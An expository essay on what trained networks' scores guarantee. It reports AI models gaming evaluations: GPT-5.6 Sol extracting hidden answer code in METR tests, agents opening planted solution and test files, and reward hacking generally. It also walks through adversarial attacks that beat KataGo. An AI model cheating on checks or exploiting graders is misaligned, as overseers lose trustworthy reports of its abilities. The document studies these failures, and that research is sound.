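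A network can also reach zero error on its training examples without learning the target. A very wide network can fit 1,000 random examples of a 30-bit parity perfectly and still do no better than guessing on the other billion inputs. Blum and Rivest's obstacle no longer applies because the network isn't small, but the gradient still contains almost no information about which bits determine the parity.

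### What gradient descent prefers

A hardness proof needs only one family of examples that is hard to learn, and the known families are unusual. In a parity, for example, changing any chosen bit reverses the answer, and no smaller group of bits helps predict it. In a majority vote of 31 random bits, by contrast, each bit has a correlation of about 0.14 with the result. With 1,000 examples, sampling noise is about 0.03, so a learner can easily detect each bit's effect and improve a little at a time. Most images and sentences seem to be more like the majority vote, since part of a picture of a dog is usually some evidence of a dog. Small improvements to a controller also tend to show in its score, as they did for the one-number plant.

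This is an observation about typical data, and it has exceptions. Ciphers and checksums are designed so that partial knowledge helps little. A parity can also arise from combining several natural judgements, as in the image task with the sloping lines.

When many functions fit the data, the result depends on which of them gradient descent reaches. The linear case is well understood. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and the answer 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit. From (0, 0), every gradient step is a multiple of (1, 2), so training ends at (1, 2), which is the fit closest to the start. The weights (5, 0) also fit, but training from (0, 0) never reaches them. Training from (4, 0) ends at (4.2, 0.4), so the result depends on the starting weights. Soudry and colleagues (2018) showed that when a linear model can separate two classes, gradient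 descent on the log loss tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them.

For very wide networks, the matrix K plays a similar role. Training first fits the components of the target with large eigenvalues, which usually vary slowly with the input. In experiments, Rahaman and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, also found that networks learn slow waves before fast ones. No comparably complete theory exists for the deep networks used in practice, whose units change a great deal during training.

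A preference for slowly varying functions helps when the right control law is smooth, so training on inputs from the reference rule is unlikely to produce the narrow flaw at 0.9 that a small mean squared error allows. The preference hurts when the law has to change sharply. A network learning to pass a tree on either side picks up the gradual part of the rule first, so if training stops early, the robot will steer too close to the trunk from a wider range of starting points. Even with this preference, a network with many inputs can still be sensitive to small changes in them, as the unstable classifiers in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* show.

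## What a good score guarantees

Most trained networks come with test results but no stability certificate. If the tests are fresh, independent and drawn from a fixed distribution, the results guarantee that the network's true average score on that distribution is within a calculable margin of its average test score. The margin doesn't depend on the network's size or how it was trained.

### What a run of successes establishes

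A controller that fails in a fraction p of runs passes n independent test runs with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A controller that fails in 0.3 per cent of runs or more has at most about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 1,000 independent trials (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). If a controller passes all 1,000, its failure rate is therefore below about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This limit is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so showing with the same confidence that a controller fails less than once in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

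A test of 1,000 trials can easily miss rarer failures. The network with the narrow flaw at 0.9 fails from 0.1 per cent of starts, so it has a 37 per cent chance of passing every trial.

If a controller succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs, the margin of error on its success rate is about two percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many runs. Similar margins hold for any score with fixed limits, but not for costs with no upper limit. Suppose a run normally costs 1, but one run in 10,000 costs a million. The true average is about 101, yet about nine out of ten series of 1,000 tests contain no such run and show an average of exactly 1.

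In a closed loop, a trial is a whole run from a randomly drawn start. A run of a thousand steps counts as one trial, because each state depends on the one before it.

The tests must also be ones that nobody used to train or choose the network. Imagine 100 controllers that each fail in 0.5 per cent of runs. Each has a 0.7 per cent chance of passing 1,000 trials, but the chance that at least one does is about 49 per cent. Anyone who picks a controller that passed and applies the usual formula will wrongly conclude that its failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. Testing the chosen controller on 1,000 new starts restores the guarantee.

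### When an opponent chooses the test

An average over random starts also gives no protection against someone who picks the start, such as 0.9 for the flawed network.

KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, has a weakness of this kind. Its network learned by playing against itself, and it chooses each move by searching through possible continuations. The positions it examines for each move are called visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, the adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

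Wang and colleagues' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple restriction on passing stopped this attack, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They then trained a second adversary against the patched version, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, this adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games. At ten million visits it still won 72 per cent, though that figure comes from only 50 games, so the exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 58 to 84 per cent.

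The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. During most of the games the adversary won, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 99 per cent, often until just before the capture. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

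KataGo's results against ordinary opponents are still accurate. Those opponents almost never set up the ring, so even millions of ordinary games might not reveal the weakness.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from ring positions. The existing adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the new networks. After further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three stronger defences by training new adversaries against each. The defences were more training on positions from known attacks, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a transformer in place of the usual convolutional network (a type designed for images and grids).

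| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, network of December 2023 | Induces the defender to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, network of May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker in the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | Ring | 512 | 81% |
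| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. For example, the separately trained attacker in the table won only 4 per cent of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding one, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But a perfect record against known attackers was a poor guide to how a network would do against the next one.

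### When the task differs from the tests

Networks can also fail without an opponent when the data they are used on differ in distribution from the test data. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

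In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained on game levels where the coin is always at the far right may learn to go right rather than to get the coin. Both goals earn the same reward on those levels, so no number of tests on new levels of the same kind could distinguish between them.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, because seeking yellow objects and seeking lines would have earned the same reward in training.

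More varied training levels can fix the problem. Placing the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels made the agent much better at getting it when it wasn't in its usual place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese near one corner, though, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large area before the agent stopped relying on location.

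*CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to seek the coin without any reward information from the new levels. The agent kept learning on those levels, so this test differs from using a network whose training has ended in a new setting.

Language models can make the same kind of error. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which the language model Gopher evaluated arithmetic expressions and could ask for missing values. When an expression had no missing values, Gopher still asked a question. This is consistent with a rule of always asking something, which produces the same behavior as asking only when necessary if every example has a missing value. One unnecessary question does little harm, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when an agent acts over many steps, a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many later actions before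 anyone notices.

### When the metric differs from the aim

The problems described so far occur when a score measures the right thing, but on too few cases or the wrong ones. Goodhart's law is about the choice of measure. The economist Charles Goodhart stated an early version in 1975, and the popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Selection alone produces a mild version of this problem. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Candidates who score 4 then have an average quality of only 2, because a very high score usually includes a positive error. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate still improves quality on average, but by less than the difference in scores.

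The problem is more serious when a candidate can raise its score without improving its quality. A heating controller scored on a thermometer's reading could switch on a lamp beside the thermometer and keep it at 20 degrees while the room stays cold. AI researchers call this reward hacking, or specification gaming.

A theorem by Skalse and colleagues, cited in *The Veto Variable* (2026), shows how hard it is to rule out reward hacking by choosing the right reward. Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. When every policy is possible, including random ones, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such functions increase in different directions, some small change in these frequencies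 raises one and lowers the other. If only a finite set of policies is allowed, two rewards can be unhackable even when neither is constant. The theorem doesn't imply that training will take a harmful step, or that the harm will be large.

Reward hacking can make a score almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

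| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success measures the model's ability to satisfy the checker. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

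The data are probably missing because models cheat more on hard tasks. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 difficult problems in an environment with no answers to find. Nearly every model looked for the answer instead of deriving it, usually after trying to solve the problem and getting stuck, and more models tended to do so on harder problems. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, also found more hacking on harder tasks. Reward hacking therefore does the most damage to scores on hard tasks, which are the most useful for comparing strong models.

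Roth and colleagues planted copies of the solutions and tests in 89 computing tasks and recorded whenever an agent accessed them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 34.5 per cent of its runs by default, in 15.9 per cent after a general warning against unintended solutions, and in none after being told not to access solution or test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro still did so in 16.3 per cent of runs when the instructions explicitly forbade reading the folder containing the files. The default rates are harder to interpret than the rates under an explicit ban, because the note in the folder, as printed in the paper, describes the files without forbidding access.

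A hacking rate is also a score, and it depends heavily on the benchmark. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other reward-hacking benchmarks. The models hacked 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks on one and at most 2 per cent on the other.

### A benchmark that measured something else

A metric can also fail to measure what it was meant to measure even when no one cheats. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from real projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 per cent of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required details that the problem didn't specify, such as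 a particular function name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the problem didn't mention.

The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. If a model couldn't pass any of these without inside information, its highest possible score would be about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

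Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified problems, which means it had seen those problems in training. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark rather than better programming. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. A second audit, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, only about 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, so at least about 10 per cent of all the tasks must be broken ones that the best model passed. Some of these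 may have had tests so weak that an incomplete fix was enough, one of the faults the audit found.

### A controller that chooses its own data

Training on reward adds another difficulty, because the controller's actions determine which states it learns from. A high return is therefore evidence mainly about the states the controller visits. Suppose a controller for the one-number plant already holds x within 0.05 of the target. Without large disturbances, it could run for a million more steps and never reach x = 0.9. Its response there would not affect its total reward, so training on that reward could not correct a bad response.

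A controller can also earn a reliable score and miss a better one. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.5, while another pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. A learner tries each machine once and then stays with whichever paid more. With probability 0.4, the second machine pays nothing, and the learner plays the first machine forever. Further tests of its strategy will correctly show an average of 0.5, but they won't show that the second machine averages 0.6. The usual remedy is to keep exploring, which is safe with slot machines but not with a plant that can't recover from some mistakes.

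Self-play has a similar problem. The ring attack still worked after Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, so they suspect the training process is responsible. An agent that only plays copies of itself may have little reason to explore strategies that neither side uses. It can then badly misjudge the positions those strategies produce without losing training games because of it.

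### Selecting for a score and aiming at it

"Training selected for this score" and "the network aims at this score" are different claims. The first means that training changed the weights in ways that raised the score. The second is a prediction that, in new situations, the network will act to raise the score, even when this conflicts with the task. People often describe a trained network as trying to maximise its reward, which conflates the two claims.

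In CoinRun, training selected for collecting coins, but the agent ran past them. Langosco and colleagues conclude that optimising a reward does not guarantee that an agent will pursue it. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success, although people tend to care more about things such as food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

Typical training methods give another reason to distinguish the claims. The reward determines how the weights change, but the network usually doesn't receive the reward as an input. After training, the network can keep working with fixed weights and without anyone computing a reward. Many different goals can also produce the same training behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and argues that training in an ambiguous environment may lead to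 goal misgeneralisation.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied which goals agents acquire in such cases. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, including unfamiliar ones. A single preference score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often for about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. The agents therefore behaved as if they had fairly consistent preferences, although the reward had not specified them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second stage had stopped rewarding them.

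It can therefore be useful to say that a network has goals without assuming that its goal is the reward. But these were small networks in mazes, and a more capable network might differ.

There is a serious argument that training might favour aiming at the score itself over honest attempts at the task, if the network can work out how its graders operate. As training becomes more varied, goals like "go to the right" stop earning high rewards, but a network that aims at the score does well in every training environment, including those where the score is flawed. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and the searches for hidden answers in Gui's experiment are also what one would expect from an agent that aims to pass tests.

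They are also what one would expect from a habit. Gui thinks the models learned a shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers, and kept using it where it no longer worked. His experiment compares finished models rather than different ways of training them, so it doesn't establish which explanation is right. Roth and colleagues' results are evidence that at least one model doesn't aim only at its score. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped opening the solution and test files when told not to, although the files could presumably still have helped it pass. But an agent that aimed only at its score might do the same if it expected a penalty for disobedience, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

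The two explanations predict different results from removing leaks in the training environments. If models search for answers out of habit, the behaviour should become much rarer. If they aim at the score, closing the known leaks would lead them to look for others.

### Getting a stronger guarantee

Tests should run in the closed loop, since accuracy on recorded data poorly predicted which networks could stabilise the drone. The tests should include the gusts and sensor errors that the plant will encounter in use, and engineers need to repeat the tests after changing the controller.

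A worst-case search looks for failures that random tests would rarely find. One confirmed failure proves that the controller can fail, but an unsuccessful search is only as reassuring as it was thorough. A thorough search can take a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues trained their ring adversary with about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The search also has to target the final version of the network, since each defence against the Go attacks worked better against old adversaries than against new ones. A stability certificate avoids this uncertainty for the states and the plant model that it covers.

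Testing a wider range of tasks extends the guarantee to more situations, but the strength of the guarantee depends more on the number of different tasks than on the number of runs. Suppose a controller succeeds in 50 runs on each of 20 randomly chosen tasks. Those 1,000 successes provide a sample of only 20 for estimating the share of tasks on which it would consistently fail. At 95 per cent confidence, that share could still be almost 14 per cent.

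A designer can also choose training tasks to expose wrong goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that it helps to select levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent earns. A CoinRun agent that runs past a reachable coin has high regret on that level, so the level appears more often in training. Selecting the levels where the agent earns the least reward works less well if some levels offer little reward even to a perfect agent.

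An independent metric helps to detect gaps between the score and the aim. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains coding models on a leaky evaluator, which bad solutions can pass, and keeps a strict evaluator for auditing. If 90 per cent of submissions passed the leaky evaluator and only 60 per cent passed the strict one, at least 30 per cent would have passed the leaky evaluator but failed the strict one. The detectors that Roth and colleagues planted work similarly. They catch only the planted hacks, so the hacking rates they measure are minimum estimates, but they don't depend on a person or a model judging whether the agent cheated.

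Another option is to score the intermediate steps of a solution. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, the evidence for it comes mainly from mathematics, where someone can check each step separately. That evidence doesn't show that such scoring would detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task.

The evaluator should be independent too. METR says it did not change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol in response to OpenAI's review. But OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

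A metric also stops being an independent check once developers train on it, because training then selects for networks that satisfy it, whether or not they behave as intended. For this reason, METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

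## Arguments about AI that rest on universality

Some people use universal approximation to argue that large networks will become intelligent, and others use it to argue that no useful network can be safe. Both arguments start from what a family of functions contains and end with a claim about trained networks.

### From approximation to intelligence

Frost and Miotti (2025), in *RA x ControlAI video*, argue that AI systems will probably come to match people at every intellectual task. Their text is the script of an animated film made with ControlAI, a group that campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI. At one point the narrator cites "fundamental principles of computation" as a reason to expect that a large enough model could do any intellectual task humans can do, and the universal approximation theorem appears on screen. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

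1. Intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs.
2. For every such function, some network comes as close to it as one likes.
3. So some large enough network behaves intelligently.
4. Training finds such a network, given enough data and computation.
5. So training will produce an intelligent machine.

The first premise is acceptable if the input includes everything the person has seen and heard so far, and the output can be a probability for each possible response. It leaves out whether the machine really thinks, a question Frost and Miotti set aside. They define general intelligence as the ability to do whatever a human could do on a computer.

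The second premise also holds for work on a computer. The theorem requires a continuous target, but messages of limited length are a finite set of separate points, and a continuous function can take any values at such points. Small errors don't build up either, because if the target is 1 for the right letter and 0 for every other, a network whose error is always below ½ still gives the right letter the highest output.

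So a network that behaves intelligently in this sense exists, but so does an equivalent lookup table. With 100 symbols and messages of 1,000 symbols, the table has 10²⁰⁰⁰ entries, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a much smaller network. Commenters on Frost and Miotti's script objected that polynomials and sine waves are universal too. A member of the film's team later accepted the objection but said the script's main author did not.

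One commenter suggested a better argument, which is that a network of moderate size can do anything a computer can do efficiently. This is the result about compact networks that Sutherland describes. It makes the existence claim much more informative, provided some efficient program could do what people do.

None of this supports the fourth step, that training finds the network. According to Sutherland's UBC course notes, finding the best weights is NP-hard in general, even for a single ramp unit scored by squared error. Like Blum and Rivest's result, this is only about the worst case, but anyone making the argument still has to give a reason to think that training will succeed.

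Some well-known claims are about learning itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts Intelligence Age will bring next leap*, Altman wrote in 2024 that humanity had discovered an algorithm that could "really, truly learn any distribution of data". Taken literally, this is false, as the hidden 30-bit parity shows. Altman also says that results keep improving with more data and computation, and there is a lot of evidence for this on the kinds of data people have tried.

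In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024), the head of Google DeepMind, makes the more careful conjecture that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. His main example is protein folding. A typical protein could take an estimated 10³⁰⁰ shapes, yet real proteins fold within milliseconds, so something in the physics must guide them. DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known structures to predict these shapes to within about the width of an atom.

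This is a good reason to expect natural patterns to be easier to learn than parities. But AlphaFold's designers built physical and evolutionary constraints into the network, so its success is weak evidence about what a generic approximator would have learned from the same data. The conjecture also depends on what counts as nature. Without the key, no known efficient algorithm can tell the output of a good cipher from noise. If ciphers count as part of nature because people do, the conjecture implies that an efficient learner could break them all.

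Hassabis also says a problem is suitable for AI when it has a huge space of possible solutions, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Go and protein folding meet all three conditions. Running a company, one of the tasks that Frost and Miotti expect AI to master, has no accurate simulator, and people disagree about the objective.

Evidence for the fourth step therefore has to come from what trained systems have done. Most of Frost and Miotti's script argues this way, extrapolating from progress since GPT-2 in 2019, and that part would be just as strong without the theorem.

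### From a changing world to impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the argument from universal approximation and also claim that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They object that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right weights. They add that it covers fixed functions on bounded regions, whereas living things deal with a changing world, and that it assumes there is a stable function to approximate.

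The first two objections are correct. The third is weaker than it looks, because a response that changes over time can still be a fixed function of everything observed so far. Nussbaum's controller, for example, follows a fixed rule that reverses its push when the plant moves the wrong way.

Landgrebe and Smith's own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence and its surroundings are complex systems, and complex systems are non-ergodic.
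2. Data from a non-ergodic process do not come from a fixed distribution.
3. A trained model has a guarantee of good performance only if its later data come from the same distribution as its training data.
4. So no one can build a model that does what human intelligence does.

A process is ergodic, roughly, if the average along one long run equals the average over many separate runs. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of many players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who gets each result equally often loses about 5 per cent a round, because one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

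Wealth in this game is non-ergodic, but the game is easy to learn because the multipliers and their probabilities never change. A learner can estimate them from past rounds and, if the rules allow partial stakes, work out that it should stake a quarter of its wealth each time. Its wealth is then multiplied by either 1.125 or 0.9 each round, and the typical player gains about 0.6 per cent a round. The second premise is therefore false as a general statement, since a process can be non-ergodic and still follow a fixed rule.

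Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack regular, recurring patterns. If so, their argument depends on the lack of patterns, which non-ergodicity does not establish. The number of usable patterns in human behaviour is an empirical question. Language models have learned many of them, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that these models produce mostly correct syntax.

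The third premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Without a fixed distribution, a system has no guarantee of working, but it can still work. In some cases a single network has controlled robot bodies it wasn't trained on, though no theorem guaranteed that it would. Landgrebe and Smith also hold that the human brain responds well to non-ergodic processes without preparation. Evolution and experience shaped the brain using only past events, so the lack of a fixed distribution can't be enough to rule out intelligence.

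They also argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a whole complex system. They use this against another argument for machine intelligence, which is based on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. This principle is the conjecture that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. They don't claim that the brain is more than physical, but simulating it this way would require knowing the state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and the equations that govern them.

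That is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle but a weak one to building a machine with the same abilities, because matching a skill doesn't require a model of the person who has it. KataGo plays Go far better than any human and contains no model of a human brain. Experiments can partly test whether this extends from one game to unfamiliar tasks in general.

### What ARC-AGI-3 scores can and cannot show

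Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines in such experiments will fail on sequences absent from their training material if testers keep the test data out of training, renew it continually and prevent developers from optimising for it.

ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to these conditions. It places a model in interactive, game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, bases its verified scores on unpublished environments, all of which humans can solve.

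When the benchmark came out in March 2026, leading models scored at most 0.5 per cent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure.

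A rise of this size between March and September counts heavily against the claim that trained models can't cope with unfamiliar sequences. The March score was not a permanent limit. Landgrebe and Smith similarly rely on an early score when they cite the 23 per cent that leading models achieved on SWE-bench Pro at its release. Later models did much better on that test too, though the benchmark is flawed.

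The ARC-AGI-3 scores still leave the larger question open. Designers gave each environment a goal that a player can reach, so success there is weak evidence about a world where the rules change or a mistake is permanent. Once developers knew the format, they could also practise on similar puzzles, which may explain some of the rise in scores. Scores also depend on the harness as well as the network. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation does not claim that the model has general intelligence.

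No number of failures could confirm that machines will never be generally intelligent, since a later machine might succeed. Landgrebe and Smith accept a version of this point when they write that flaws in benchmarks do not prove their thesis. One success would refute the thesis, but only if both sides had agreed beforehand on what would count as success. Landgrebe and Smith don't name a level of performance that would change their minds.

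### From universality to inevitable failure

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, claims to prove that no useful network can be perfectly safe. The central proof has four steps:

1. Almost every smooth function is dense with catastrophic points, where a tiny change in the input changes the output drastically.
2. The functions that solve real-world tasks are of this kind, as adversarial examples show.
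3. A universal approximator can approximate such functions.
4. So every useful universal approximator has dense catastrophic failures.

Universality describes what a family of networks can approximate, so it doesn't show that any particular network in the family has a given failure. The two ramp units that control the one-number plant (next x = 2x + u) belong to a universal family, but their output never changes more than twice as fast as x, so moving x by 0.001 changes the input to the plant by at most 0.002. Polynomials are also a universal family. If every member of a universal family had to show all the behavior the family can approximate, even the straight line y = x would have large changes in output from tiny changes in input.

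Yao's second premise is meant to close this gap, since a network that has to solve a catastrophic task can't avoid catastrophes. The evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that people hardly notice but that alter the network's answer. Suppose such a change makes a network label a picture of a dog as a toaster. The picture still shows a dog, so the correct answer hasn't changed. The network is therefore unstable where the task is stable, whereas the premise requires the task itself to be unstable.

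The first premise is also wrong. Yao attributes it to Whitney, who proved in 1955 that a typical smooth map from the plane to itself has two kinds of singularity, folds and cusps. Folds lie along curves and cusps are isolated points, so most points in the plane are neither. A fold isn't dangerous in itself. For example, the function x² has a fold at x = 0, where its output changes more slowly than anywhere else.

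Another of Yao's theorems is about a network chosen at random from a very large family. Training doesn't choose networks at random, so the theorem wouldn't describe trained networks even if it were correct. Yao concedes that training favours locally stable regions but replies that this gives no guarantee outside the training data. That is true, but the lack of a safety guarantee doesn't show that a trained network will fail.

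For ramp networks, Yao counts every input close to a unit's corner as unstable. By this count, more than 40 per cent of the inputs to a network with 100 units and two input variables are unstable. But at a corner the output changes slope without jumping, and the change in slope can be tiny. If a network approximates x²/2 between 0 and 1 with 1,000 equally wide straight pieces, every input is within 0.0005 of an end of a piece, but the slope changes by only 0.001 at each corner and never exceeds 1. Adding more pieces brings the corners closer together, but it also brings the network closer to x²/2, which is stable.

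Yao uses the same reasoning to calculate a maximum safe complexity of about 0.00003 units or weights. A network with one weight fixed at zero is far above this limit even though it outputs 0 for every input, so the limit can't be a measure of danger.

Yao's remaining argument uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to changes in its weights. In large trained networks, the ratio of the matrix's largest to smallest eigenvalue is typically between 10⁶ and 10⁸, and Yao infers that small changes in the input can change behaviour drastically. But sensitivity to weights is different from sensitivity to inputs. In the model y = x₁ + x₂, for example, both weights are 1. If x₁ is usually about 1 in size and x₂ about 0.001, and the two are independent and average zero, the ratio is a million, because changing the second weight barely affects the output.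 Yet a small change to either input changes the output by the same small amount.

Yao derives further impossibilities from the main theorem, including that no universal approximator can guarantee the safety of another. Yao argues that a verifier able to handle arbitrary networks would itself be a universal approximator, and therefore unsafe. This argument depends on the flawed theorem. It also assumes that a verifier has to handle every network, whereas the certificate for the one-number plant, for example, has to cover only one network.

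The unstable classifiers and the repeated attacks on Go programs are much better evidence of limits like the one Yao claims, because those results are about training procedures and trained networks. But they don't imply that every trained network fails near every input.

### From possible policies to actual goals

Universality comes up again in disputes about whether trained networks will have goals of their own. Here people on opposite sides start from the same fact, that deep learning fits functions to data. The reassuring version of the argument is:

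1. A trained network is a function fitted to data.
2. A fitted function does not contain the measure used to fit it.
3. So there is no reason to expect a trained network to pursue a goal.

Linear regression supports the second premise, since the line it fits doesn't itself minimise anything. Likewise, a network trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal.

Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow, because some functions are easiest to compute by searching for the option that best serves some aim, which need not be the training loss. For instance, a network that returns good chess moves could compute them by looking ahead at possible replies. Calling a network a function approximator doesn't specify how it computes its outputs, and two networks with the same outputs in training can compute them in very different ways.

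Suppose two controllers for the one-number plant may each apply only −1, 0 or 1. Both receive x and the plant's multiplier, which is always 2 during training. The first controller searches by calculating the next state for each of the three allowed values and applying the one that brings x closest to 0. The second ignores the multiplier and compares x with two thresholds, applying −1 above 0.25, 1 below −0.25 and 0 in between.

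With a multiplier of 2, the two controllers act alike apart from ties at the thresholds, so testing them on this plant can't distinguish them. If the multiplier becomes 3 and x is 0.2, the searching controller applies −1, moving x to −0.4. The other applies 0, moving x to 0.6, which is outside the new recoverable set. The search still works on the new plant because it uses the multiplier to calculate each input's effect. If its target had been wrong in a way that training didn't reveal, it would have steered the plant toward that target just as effectively.

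Universality doesn't support the claim that a trained network poses a substantial risk of harm, because the same family of networks can approximate every harmless policy as well as every harmful one. The alarming version of the argument holds that networks can approximate any policy, that some policies are harmful, and that a trained network may therefore be harmful. This conclusion follows only if "may" means that the architecture doesn't rule out harm, which is equally true of polynomials and lookup tables.

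Counting policies doesn't help. Imagine that 1,000 policies fit the training data equally well and 999 of them are harmful. If gradient descent reaches the harmless one in 99 runs out of 100, the risk is 1 per cent, whatever the count suggests. To argue that a particular kind of training is dangerous, someone would need evidence for three further claims:

- The harmful policy scores about as well in training as the intended one. Otherwise training works against it.
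- Training reaches policies of this kind often enough to matter, given its preferences and starting weights.
- The network will meet situations in use where the two policies act differently.

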